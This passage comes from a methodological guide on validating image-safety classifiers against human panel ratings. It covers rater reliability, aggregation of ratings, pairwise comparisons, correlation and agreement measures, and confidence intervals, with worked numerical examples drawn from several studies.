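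The 25% is a poor guide to ordinary images because Rastogi and colleagues' selection favoured this kind of disagreement. Among equally divided images, they prioritised those where most policy raters disagreed with the submitter. For 366 of the 1,000 images, only the submitter voted unsafe. The researchers also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether the disagreement came from policy training or from the raters' backgrounds.

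The classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 also passed many of the bias images that the panel found harmful. A classifier that agrees well with policy raters may therefore still poorly predict how a varied public sees the same images.

### What raters react to besides the content

Raters could explain their answers in a comment box, and Wang and colleagues analysed the resulting 5,372 comments. About a sixth of the ratings came with a comment, and a third of the raters never left one. The comments therefore give a good idea of the reasons people had, but not of how common each reason was.

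Many comments were about flaws in the picture. The instructions didn't mention image quality, but people often called distorted faces and bodies disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Another noticed a distorted face in a different picture but still considered the picture harmless. Some also considered it harmful when a picture didn't match its prompt.

Image quality can distort a comparison between generators. If an unfamiliar generator draws more misshapen faces than the training generator, the panel may rate its images as less safe even when the intended content is the same. A classifier that ignores the misshapen faces would then agree less with the panel. The researcher can check for this by asking the panel a separate question about image quality.

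An obvious harm such as nudity also seemed to distract people from other problems in the same picture, such as stereotypes. When a test covers several kinds of harm, rating each one separately may be worth the extra time.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the task's guidelines influence which images people flag and how they justify it. The evidence seems indirect, because all the raters worked under the same instructions. They used GPT-4o to look for moral language and found none in the instructions but some in 24.4% of the comments. So people gave moral reasons unprompted, but this doesn't show what they would have done under other instructions. Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that wording matters, because they varied the question.

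### Rater reliability and the ceiling on correlation

Rater reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between images, and not noise or differences between raters. Suppose that each image has a true average, which is the mean rating it would get if everyone in the relevant population rated it. An individual's rating is this average plus a personal deviation. If σ²ᵢ is the variance of the true averages across images and σ²ₑ is the variance of the deviations, the reliability of a single rating is

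$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Averaging the ratings of k independent people leaves the differences between images as they were and divides the variance of the deviations by k. The reliability of the panel mean is then

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It also leads to a limit on how well any classifier can do. The noise left in the panel mean has nothing to do with the classifier's scores, so it can only weaken the correlation between the two, apart from luck. If r* is the correlation between the scores and the true averages, the expected correlation with the panel mean is

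$$r = r^{*}\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

Since r* can't exceed 1, the largest expected correlation is the square root of the panel mean's reliability.

If we treat the DIVE figure of 0.24 as the reliability of a single rating, the formula gives a reliability of 0.72 / 1.48, or about 0.49, for three raters. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.70. With 25 raters, the reliability is 6 / 6.76, or about 0.89, and the ceiling is about 0.94.

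| Raters per image | Reliability of the panel mean | Largest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

A classifier that perfectly reproduced the population's average ratings would thus have a correlation of only about 0.70 with a panel of three, and might look mediocre. If a real classifier has a correlation of 0.60 with that panel, dividing by 0.70 gives an estimated correlation of 0.86 with the true averages. With 25 raters, the same classifier should have a correlation of about 0.81. Researchers should also publish the uncorrected figure, since any error in the estimated reliability affects the corrected figure.

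Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many raters to recruit. If a single rater's reliability is 0.24, the panel's mean rating needs 13 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 and 29 to reach 0.9.

Using 0.24 this way is an approximation. Rastogi and colleagues cite Krippendorff for their measure, and his alpha has several versions. The version for evenly spaced numerical scores is close to ρ₁, but the others can differ from it.

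Reliability also depends on the images. If a broader set had four times DIVE's variance between images and raters' deviations stayed the same, the reliability of a single rating would rise from 0.24 to 0.56, and the ceiling for three raters from 0.70 to 0.89. Researchers therefore can't reuse a reliability figure from another dataset. They should also estimate reliability separately for familiar and unfamiliar images, because less reliable ratings on one set can lower the classifier's correlation with them even if the classifier works just as well.

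If the same people rate every image, a harsh rater raises all the panel means by the same amount and the correlation doesn't change. In DIVE, different people rated different images, so an image could get a high mean just because its raters were harsh. If images are assigned randomly and each person rates enough of them, the researcher can remove most of this effect by subtracting each person's average from their ratings.

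Adding raters only helps if they come from the population whose judgments the study is meant to measure. Twenty-five men in their fifties could produce a very reliable mean rating, but it would estimate only how men in their fifties judge risk.

### Language models in place of raters

Collecting twenty-five ratings per image is expensive, and a language model could produce them for very little money. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model. They gave it the image and the prompt and asked for a harm score from 0 to 4. In one setup they also told it to take the perspective of a particular demographic group, and in another they added example ratings.

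Kendall's tau was used to compare the model's scores with each group's ratings. It is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of images in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.024 without a demographic description to about 0.23 with one, and adding examples made almost no further difference.

The published prompts that include a demographic description also explain that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. The prompt without a description omits this explanation. The model may therefore have done better because the scale was explained, rather than because it had learned to rate the images as each group does. A fair comparison would explain the scale in both versions.

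Rastogi and colleagues rightly describe a tau of 0.23 as low, but the ratings are also noisy. Each image received about 32 ratings spread over 30 groups, so each group usually supplied only one. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.24, even a perfect judge would have an expected Pearson correlation of about 0.49 with single ratings, and tau tends to be lower than Pearson's r on the same data.

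A larger model would probably do better, but it couldn't replace the panel in this kind of test, because the test is meant to check whether a model's judgements match people's.

### Whether higher ratings mean more severe images

People also differ systematically in how they use the scale. Rastogi and colleagues noticed in 2024 that some groups gave more ratings at the ends and others gave more in the middle. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues examined whether people's ratings rise with severity. They call a rater responsive to severity if the images the rater scores higher are more likely to be truly unsafe, and if the rater also tends to give higher scores to images above any given severity threshold than to images below it.

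Nobody can observe true severity, so Mishra and colleagues use a safe/unsafe reference instead. This is either the policy raters' labels or the ratings from everyone in the crowd except the people being tested.

To measure the first condition, they take all the images to which a rater gave the score s and find the share p(s) that the reference calls unsafe. This share should rise at every step of the scale. For each score they compute

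$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left[p(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} p(j)\right]$$

which rewards a rise over the lower scores and penalises a fall. They add up the results and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a five-point scale.

In an invented example, the shares of unsafe images among those that one rater, Ana, scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%, which gives her a value of 0.80. For a second rater, Ben, the share is 0% at a score of 0 and 50% at every other score, which gives him a value of 0.33. Ben can pick out harmless images, but an image he scores 4 is no more likely to be unsafe than one he scores 1.

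The measure for the second condition is essentially the probability that the rater scored a random unsafe image higher than a random safe one. Ordinary rank correlations capture something similar, and they can miss a problem like Ben's. Mishra and colleagues simulated 30 raters who gave 0 to most images and random higher scores to the severe ones. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations were about as high as for normal raters, while the first measure dropped sharply. A classifier could likewise correlate well with a panel whose upper scores contain little information about severity.

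The results on the DIVE ratings depended on which reference raters each group was compared with. Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the first measure when compared with the policy raters, but about as well as other groups on the second. Black groups scored lowest on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd. A low score may therefore mean only that a group judges severity differently from the reference raters, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

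They suggest picking the most responsive raters within each group. That makes sense when the raters' job is to help improve a policy-based system. But in a test of perception, choosing raters by how closely they follow the policy labels would turn the panel into another set of policy raters.

### Combining the ratings

The researcher usually needs one value per image to compare with the classifier's risk score. Suppose five people rate one image 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and rate another 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Both images have a mean of 2.6, but their medians are 1 and 3. If ratings above 3 count as unsafe, a majority considers each image safe.

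The mean is usually the best choice for a correlation because it uses the full value of every rating and the Spearman-Brown formula applies to it directly. But it hides that two of the five people gave the first image the most unsafe rating possible, so researchers should publish the spread of the ratings next to it. The mean also treats all the steps on the scale as equal, and Ben's ratings show that they may not be.

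The median is less sensitive to one careless or extreme rater. But with five raters it can take only five values, so a large test set would contain thousands of ties, and the classifier would get no credit for ordering tied images correctly.

Rastogi and colleagues summarised each DIVE image by its most common score. On average, about 15 of the roughly 32 raters had given that score, so slightly more than half of the ratings differed from it. Mishra and colleagues also used the most common score and found similar trends with the median and the mean.

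A majority vote suits a policy question with two possible answers, but it discards the graded ratings needed to test whether a classifier orders images by risk as people do. It can also make people look more consistent than they are. Palaskar and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing each annotator with the majority vote of three, which included that annotator's own vote. The resulting F1 of 91% is therefore probably too high. Comparing each annotator only with the others would avoid this problem.

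Raters can also discuss their disagreements, or someone else can settle them. Wang, Díaz and colleagues describe a protocol in which raters score the content and write down their reasons, and arbitrators then review disagreements and decide the final label. This is useful when some raters may have missed a detail or misread a policy. It is less suitable for measuring perception, because raters can disagree without anyone being wrong, and a confident person can sway the others. Ratings given after a discussion are also no longer independent, so the Spearman-Brown formula doesn't apply to them. Any discussion should come after everyone has given a rating alone.

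### Comparing two images at a time

The researcher can show raters two images and ask which is less safe, instead of asking them to score each image. A harsh rater and a lenient one can then give the same answer, because neither has to decide whether an image is a 3 or a 4.

The main drawback is the number of pairs. A set of 1,000 images has 499,500 of them, so in practice people judge a sample, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each image. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people pick image i over image j depends on the difference between their scores:

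$$P(i \text{ less safe than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

These scores rank the images by safety but don't measure how safe each one is. The least safe image in a set of kitchens could still be acceptable, so the researcher also needs ordinary ratings for at least some of the images to know where in the ranking the unsafe ones begin.

Pairwise comparisons are also useful for checking an existing scale. To check SafeAtlas-VL's five risk levels against human judgment, Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 500 pairs each. The examples were images, users' requests about images, and responses to those requests. Annotators could call a tie, which counted as a failure to follow the intended order.

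| Difference between levels | Intended order | Tie | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Annotators often saw no difference between adjacent levels, and they reversed the intended order less often than the 61.8% alone might suggest. When they chose one example over the other, they followed the intended order about 80% of the time on adjacent levels and 93% on wider gaps. When both examples came from the same level, they called a tie 67.6% of the time.

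Wang and colleagues' definitions may explain some of the trouble with adjacent levels. For requests and responses, they set the level by combining the labels from three AI safety classifiers. The middle levels therefore contain examples that the classifiers labeled differently, which are not necessarily examples of medium severity. A person could reasonably rate an example with mixed labels as worse than one that all three classifiers labeled unsafe.

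In a second check, five annotators compared 600 pairs of images that a classifier trained on these levels had scored from 0 to 100. They agreed with the classifier's order in 34.4% of pairs less than 5 points apart, 52.5% of pairs 5 to 15 points apart, and 86.8% of pairs 15 to 30 points apart. Agreement reached 96.6% for pairs at least 50 points apart. Ties again counted against the classifier, so agreement could fall below half. An operator would therefore have little basis in human judgement for choosing between thresholds of 60 and 63 on this scale.

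## Computing agreement between classifier scores and human ratings

Each image has a mean rating from the human panel and a risk score from the classifier. A correlation measures whether the two rise together across images, but the researcher needs other measures to tell whether the classifier's scores are too high or too low.

### Three correlations on eight images

In this invented example, a panel rated eight images from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe), and a classifier gave each image a risk score. The fourth column shows each risk score converted to the panel's scale by multiplying it by 4 and adding 1.

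| Image | Panel mean | Risk score | Score on the 1–5 scale | Panel rank | Score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Beach picnic | 1.4 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Red paint on a floor | 2.0 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Boxing match | 2.6 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Street fight | 3.2 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Car crash | 4.0 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Serious wound | 4.8 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 7 | 7 |
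| Graphic death | 5.0 | 0.95 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 |

If x is the panel mean and y the classifier's score, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The panel's mean ratings average 3.0, and the classifier's converted scores average 2.9. The kitchen's panel rating is 2.0 below average and its converted score is 1.7 below, so it adds 2.0 × 1.7 = 3.4 to the numerator of r. The red paint's panel rating is 1.0 below average but its converted score is 0.5 above, so it subtracts 0.5. Over all eight images, the numerator is 12.48. The squared deviations add up to 16 for the panel and, by coincidence, 12.48 for the classifier, so r is 12.48 / √(16 × 12.48), or 0.88. The original risk scores give the same r, because stretching or shifting a column doesn't change it.

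The Spearman correlation, rho, is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When no images tie there is a shortcut, in which d is the difference between an image's two ranks and n is the number of images:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The classifier ranks the red paint three places too high, which pushes the boxing match, the street fight and the car crash down one place each. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which total 12, so rho is 1 − 72/504, or 0.86.

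Kendall's tau looks at pairs of images. If C is the number of pairs that the classifier and the panel put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Eight images make 28 pairs. The classifier orders three of them wrongly, all involving the red paint, so tau is 22/28, or 0.79. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, so 0.79 doesn't mean worse agreement than the rho of 0.86. Tau is also easier to interpret, because it follows directly from the share of pairs in the right order, here 89%.

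Without the red paint, rho and tau would both be 1, but r would be only 0.97. The classifier would order the images correctly but still score the middle of the range too low to fit a straight line. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) show the same contrast with invented data in *Ties Matter*. Noisy scores that roughly follow a line do better on Pearson, while perfectly ordered scores that follow a curve do better on Kendall. They recommend reporting both correlations when order and linearity both matter. An operator who only sets a threshold needs the order to be right, but a researcher who averages risk scores over thousands of generated images also relies on the distances between scores and should look at r.

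### Ties on a five-point scale

If one person rates 1,000 images on a five-point scale, at least 200 must share a rating. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) used human ratings of text in which the average proportion of ties was 0.557. Averaging ratings across a panel reduces ties, but if most images in the sample are safe, many will still have a mean of exactly 1.

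For Spearman, tied images share the average of the ranks they would have taken up. The researcher then computes Pearson's r on those ranks, because the shortcut is no longer exact. Ties also limit how high rho can go. If a share p of the images has rating k, and the classifier gives every image a different score, the highest possible rho in a large sample is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k p_k^3}$$

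If a classifier gives every image a different score and the images are spread evenly over the five human ratings, the highest possible Spearman correlation is 0.98, so the ties in the ratings hardly matter. If 90% of the images are rated 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other four ratings, the maximum drops to 0.52. This limit applies even to a classifier that never scores a safer image above a less safe one, because it gives different scores to safe images that all have the same rating.

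Kendall's tau has several versions that treat ties differently. Let T with subscript h be the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, T with subscript m the number tied only in the classifier's scores, and T with subscript hm the number tied in both. Tau-b, the version in most software, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

Deutsch and colleagues, who study automatic scoring of translations, object that tau-b gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie. In their example, people rate six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scoring method gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets a single pair out of 15 wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which invents differences in six pairs that people considered equal. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy instead:

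$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

This gives 0.93 and 0.60. A classifier with finely graded scores would almost never produce an exact tie, so two scores also count as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to maximise the accuracy. The researcher should choose that threshold on separate images, or the result will look better than it is.

Pairwise accuracy suits single grades or labels a group has agreed on, where a tie means people saw no difference. When ratings are averaged across a panel, a tie is partly luck, since one rater changing an answer by a point would break it. Tau-b seems fairer for these averages.

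### Scores bunched near 0 and 1

Some classifiers give nearly every image a score close to 0 or 1. Suppose the images are spread evenly over the five ratings, and a classifier gives 0 to all those rated 1, 2 or 3 and 1 to the rest. Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both 0.87, about the same as for the classifier in the table. But this classifier gives a kitchen and a street fight the same score, and an operator can't make the filter stricter by moving the threshold between 0 and 1.

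If the scores are close to 0 and 1 but differ slightly from one another, the Spearman and Pearson correlations can differ. The step from 0.0002 to 0.0009 counts as much as any other difference in rank for Spearman, but it barely affects Pearson. The log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), spread such scores out, here to about −8.5 and −7.0, so computing Pearson's r on them shows whether the small differences follow the ratings. This doesn't help if the software has already rounded the scores.

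Scores often bunch near 0 and 1 in models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one such model, which checks requests to chatbots and their replies, some with images. Of its scores, 99.8% were at 0 or 1. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless content to be flagged, the model's recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a likely explanation. The written reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the model then assigns that label a probability close to 1. One of the paper's remedies is to sample several chains of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities.

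Using means instead of medians can raise a correlation considerably. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, sampled 20 ratings of each text summary from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and compared them with ratings by three experts. On the summaries that all three experts rated the same for relevance, rho was 0.49 using medians and 0.60 using means. The experts' median and mean are identical on those summaries, so the whole gain must come from the model's ratings, whose means distinguish between summaries with the same median.

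Bunched scores cause another problem when the researcher averages correlations computed separately for each kind of harm. If the classifier gives every spam image a 0, the correlation for spam is undefined, and software often leaves it out of the average without warning. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a scoring method could exploit this. When they sorted one method's scores into a few wide buckets, its average correlation rose substantially because many groups had dropped out. The researcher should report how many kinds of harm each average includes.

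### When the scores are the wrong size

Pearson's r is 1 for any two columns related by a rising straight line, whatever its slope or starting point. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Similarly, if the classifier in the table scored every image one point lower, all three correlations would stay the same. (Two scores would fall below 1, but this doesn't affect the argument.) However, an operator who blocks everything scored 3 or more would no longer block the image of the car crash.

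The simplest measure of this kind of error is the mean absolute error, the average distance between score and panel mean:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - x_i|$$

The mean absolute error is 0.50 points for the original scores and 1.20 for the lowered ones. The researcher can compare these errors with the error from giving every image the same score. Scoring all eight images 2.9 gives an error of 1.25, so the lowered scores are hardly better. On a sample where 90% of images have a panel mean of 1 and the rest are spread evenly from 2 to 5, scoring every image 1 gives an error of only 0.25. A small error on mostly safe images is therefore weak evidence of agreement by itself.

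Lin's concordance coefficient combines the pattern and the size of the scores in one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

where σ with subscript xy is the covariance, and the other symbols are the variances and means of the two columns. As *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* sets out, it equals Pearson's r multiplied by a factor that is 1 only if the two columns have the same mean and the same spread. The coefficient is 0.87 for the original scores and 0.65 for the lowered ones.

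Some classifiers return a grade instead of a score. For these there is weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two sets of grades with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here o is the share of images that the panel graded i and the classifier graded j, and e is the share expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated. With these squared weights, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. Ordinary kappa, which is used for unordered labels, counts all disagreements equally. Rounding both columns in the table to whole numbers gives a weighted kappa of 0.91. This is also Lin's coefficient for the rounded numbers, because the two formulas are equivalent with squared weights.

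The area under the ROC curve (AUC) connects the graded ratings with a yes/no decision. The researcher first chooses a cut-off on the panel's scale and counts every image above it as unsafe. The AUC is then the probability that a random unsafe image has a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(y_{\text{unsafe}} > y_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(y_{\text{unsafe}} = y_{\text{safe}})$$

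With a cut-off of 3 on the human ratings, four images count as unsafe and four as safe. The classifier correctly orders 14 of the 16 pairs of one unsafe and one safe image, for an AUC of 0.88. With a cut-off of 4.5, only the wound and the death count as unsafe, and the AUC is 1. Because the choice of cut-off changes the AUC, the researcher should fix it before looking at the scores.

| Measure | Original scores | One point lower | Use |
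|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.88 | 0.88 | Whether distances between scores match distances between ratings |
| Spearman's rho | 0.86 | 0.86 | Whether the order is right |
| Kendall's tau | 0.79 | 0.79 | The same, in terms of pairs |
| Mean absolute error | 0.50 | 1.20 | The typical error in points |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.87 | 0.65 | Whether the scores could stand in for the panel means |
| Weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.71 | Agreement between grades |
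| AUC, cut-off 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Separating unsafe from safe at any threshold |

An operator can correct a constant error by adding a point to every score, but this would not move the red paint to its correct position relative to the other images. This is a good reason to report a correlation first. The mean absolute error and Lin's coefficient also depend on how the researcher converts risk scores to the five-point scale. A risk score of 0.5 may mean that the image has an even chance of breaking a rule, not that it is moderately severe. If the researcher guesses the conversion, a large error could come from that guess rather than from the classifier, so it is better to fit the conversion on separate images.

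Operators who read the risk score as a probability need it to be calibrated as well, meaning that of the images scored 0.8, about 80% are in fact unsafe. The usual measure groups verdicts into bins by the classifier's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where bin b holds n of the N verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest text-safety classifiers it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates than its own model. A good ranking thus doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

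### Rank and size together: FVH-Bench

Zhu and colleagues report agreement in both order and size in validating the automated scores for FVH-Bench. They used three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) as judges to rate the output of 11 image generators on three scales from 1 to 5: how well the picture matched the prompt, how fully it showed the harm the prompt asked for, and how well it would serve the harmful purpose. They then averaged the three judges' scores.

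To check these averages against human ratings, Zhu and colleagues selected 300 generated images, 60 for each of five harmful functions, from all 11 generators. Three raters practised on ten other images and then scored each of the 300 independently. They saw the images in random order and didn't know which generator had made them or what scores the models and other raters had given. Spearman correlations between the judges' average scores and the raters' average scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 over the three scales, and mean absolute errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 points. The correlations show that the judges ordered the images much as the raters did, and the errors rule out the possibility that the judges' scores were consistently a whole point too high or too low.

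This is strong evidence that the automated scores work on FVH-Bench, but it covers only images from that benchmark. The judges also saw each image's prompt and, for the two harm scales, definitions of the relevant harm. The raters had the same information, so the comparison is fair, but a classifier that screens uploads sees only the image. The prompt can make a large difference. Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, caught 43% of FVH-Bench's harmful images with the prompt and 15% without it. The scale for how well an image matches its prompt doesn't measure harm.

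Zhu and colleagues deliberately included images from across the range of scores, and they warn that the correlations may not hold for the benchmark's natural mix. The average score in that mix for how fully the picture showed the harm was 4.46 out of 5, and with so many images near the top of the scale, the correlation would probably be lower. The correlations with human ratings also apply to the average of three judges. Pairs of single judges correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.93, so they ranked images similarly, but this doesn't show that any one of them would match people as well as the average did.

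### How many images

A correlation computed on a sample of images will differ somewhat from the correlation over all such images. The usual confidence interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity z with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The researcher converts the two ends of the interval back to r with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). For the eight images in the table, r is 0.88, z is 1.39, and the 95% interval for r runs from 0.47 to 0.98. This example only illustrates the formula, because eight images are too few to establish much about a classifier.

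| Images | Interval if r = 0.5 | Interval if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images. To estimate the correlation to within about 0.05, the researcher needs about 200 images if it is near 0.8 and nearly 900 if it is near 0.5. A sample chosen in the expectation of a high correlation may therefore be too small if the correlation turns out to be lower.

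The formula also works as an approximation for Spearman correlations, although the interval should be slightly wider. For the lowest correlation that Zhu and colleagues report, 0.89 on 300 images, it gives an interval of about 0.86 to 0.91. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared GPT-4.1-mini's choices of the better of two images for a given user with the majority verdict of three experts on 120 cases. The correlation was 0.81, which gives an interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86.

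Lei and colleagues report 84.2% agreement, a kappa of 0.72 and a rho of 0.75 on whether a single image respected the user's limits. Reporting several measures lets readers check them against each other. With only two verdicts, pass and fail, 84.2% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.69, so either the agreement figure or the kappa is probably wrong or comes from a different calculation.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled. A different panel of raters could give a different correlation. Noise in the ratings also limits how high the correlation can be, and adding images doesn't raise that limit.

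### Images that come in groups

Fisher's formula assumes that every image is independent of the others. Test images often come in groups that share a prompt, a concept or a source, and a classifier that misjudges one picture of a group is likely to misjudge the rest. If each group has m images, and the within-group correlation is ρ with subscript g (0 if images in a group are no more alike than any others, 1 if they are identical), the design effect is

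$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho_g, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

Suppose a researcher tests 500 images covering 51 harmful combinations, as many as in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the within-group correlation is 0.3. Each combination forms a group of about 9.8 images, so the design effect is 1 + 8.8 × 0.3, or about 3.64. The 500 images therefore provide as much information as about 137 independent ones. If r is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval widens from 0.43–0.56 to 0.36–0.62.

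Adding more pictures of the same combinations would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 51 / 0.3 = 170 no matter how many the researcher adds. Adding new combinations would help much more.

The design effect is only a rough guide for a correlation, although it is exact for an average, so resampling whole groups is safer. The researcher draws 51 groups at random, allowing repeats, computes the correlation on all their images, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used this method on 1,600 text summaries that 16 systems had written for the same 100 news articles. Narayanan resampled articles rather than individual summaries because summaries of the same article are not independent.

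### Why a tiny p-value is weak evidence

Papers often report a p-value next to a correlation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. Hardly anyone expects a working safety classifier to be unrelated to human judgement, so ruling that out shows little. The p-value also shrinks as the sample grows, even if agreement stays the same.

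*OutSafe-Bench* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a jury of language models that scores how risky other models' outputs are. On 936 samples rated by three trained people, the correlation between the jury's scores and the human ratings was rho = 0.572, with p below 10⁻⁸². This is moderate agreement, although Yan and colleagues call it a strong positive correlation that confirms the reliability of their evaluation. The confidence interval, roughly 0.53 to 0.61, shows that the sample was large enough to measure the agreement well. It is more useful than the p-value, because with 936 samples any correlation above about 0.064 has a p-value below 0.05.

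The pooled figure also mixes very different material:

| Samples | Number | Spearman's rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 360 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| English text | 360 | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| Images | 180 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| Audio | 18 | 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.88 |
| Video | 18 | 0.31 | −0.19 to 0.68 |

The intervals here come from Fisher's formula. Only 180 of the 936 samples are images, and agreement on those (0.77) was clearly higher than the overall figure. However, the jury saw only a model's written description of each image, so even the 0.77 doesn't measure how well a classifier judges pictures. Yan and colleagues attribute the low correlation for video to the small sample. The small sample explains why the estimate is so uncertain, but not necessarily why it is low, since the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly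 high.

Yan and colleagues also compare their weighted jury with its best single member. The main text gives correlations of 0.568 for the jury and 0.559 for the member, a gain of 0.009. The supplement gives 0.506 and 0.421, a gain of 0.085, for what appears to be the same comparison on the same 936 samples. A significance test could not show which pair of figures is correct.

### When the raters disagree

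A single correlation can also make a classifier look as good as a person when it isn't. Elangovan and colleagues show this with a large set of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Elangovan and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement among the people, and between the people's majority answer and Claude 3 Sonnet's.

| Sentence pairs | People with each other | Model with the human majority |
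|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to match people as well as they match each other, but this is because of the disputed pairs, where people's own agreement is low. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a program that assigns labels at random and showed that even it can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other when enough items are disputed. This can happen because when two people give different answers, a third answer can't lower the agreement and may match one of them.

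The comparison in the table somewhat favors the human raters, because the second row includes only pairs on which they all agreed, which forces their figure to 1.00. The model disagreed with the unanimous panel on about 11% of those pairs, which is more informative. The equivalent for an image-safety classifier is flagging a picture that every rater calls safe, or passing one that every rater calls unsafe.

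Researchers can therefore report agreement separately for images on which the panel agreed and images on which it was split. They should include a measure that depends on the size of the ratings as well as their order, such as alpha, because the images on which the panel agreed tend to lie at the ends of the scale, and a wide spread by itself raises a correlation. In Elangovan and colleagues' results for the coherence of text summaries, the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions. When the analysis was limited to summaries on which three experts agreed, the language model Mistral Large's rho rose from 0.56 to 0.62, while its alpha fell from 0.49 to 0.35. The alpha probably fell because the model never gave the lowest rating and almost never the highest, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

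Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't reduce the panel to a single value. They group items by the median human rating. Within each group they compare the distribution of all the human ratings with the distribution of the model's:

$$JS_b = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,JS\left(P_k^{\text{human}}, P_k^{\text{model}}\right)$$

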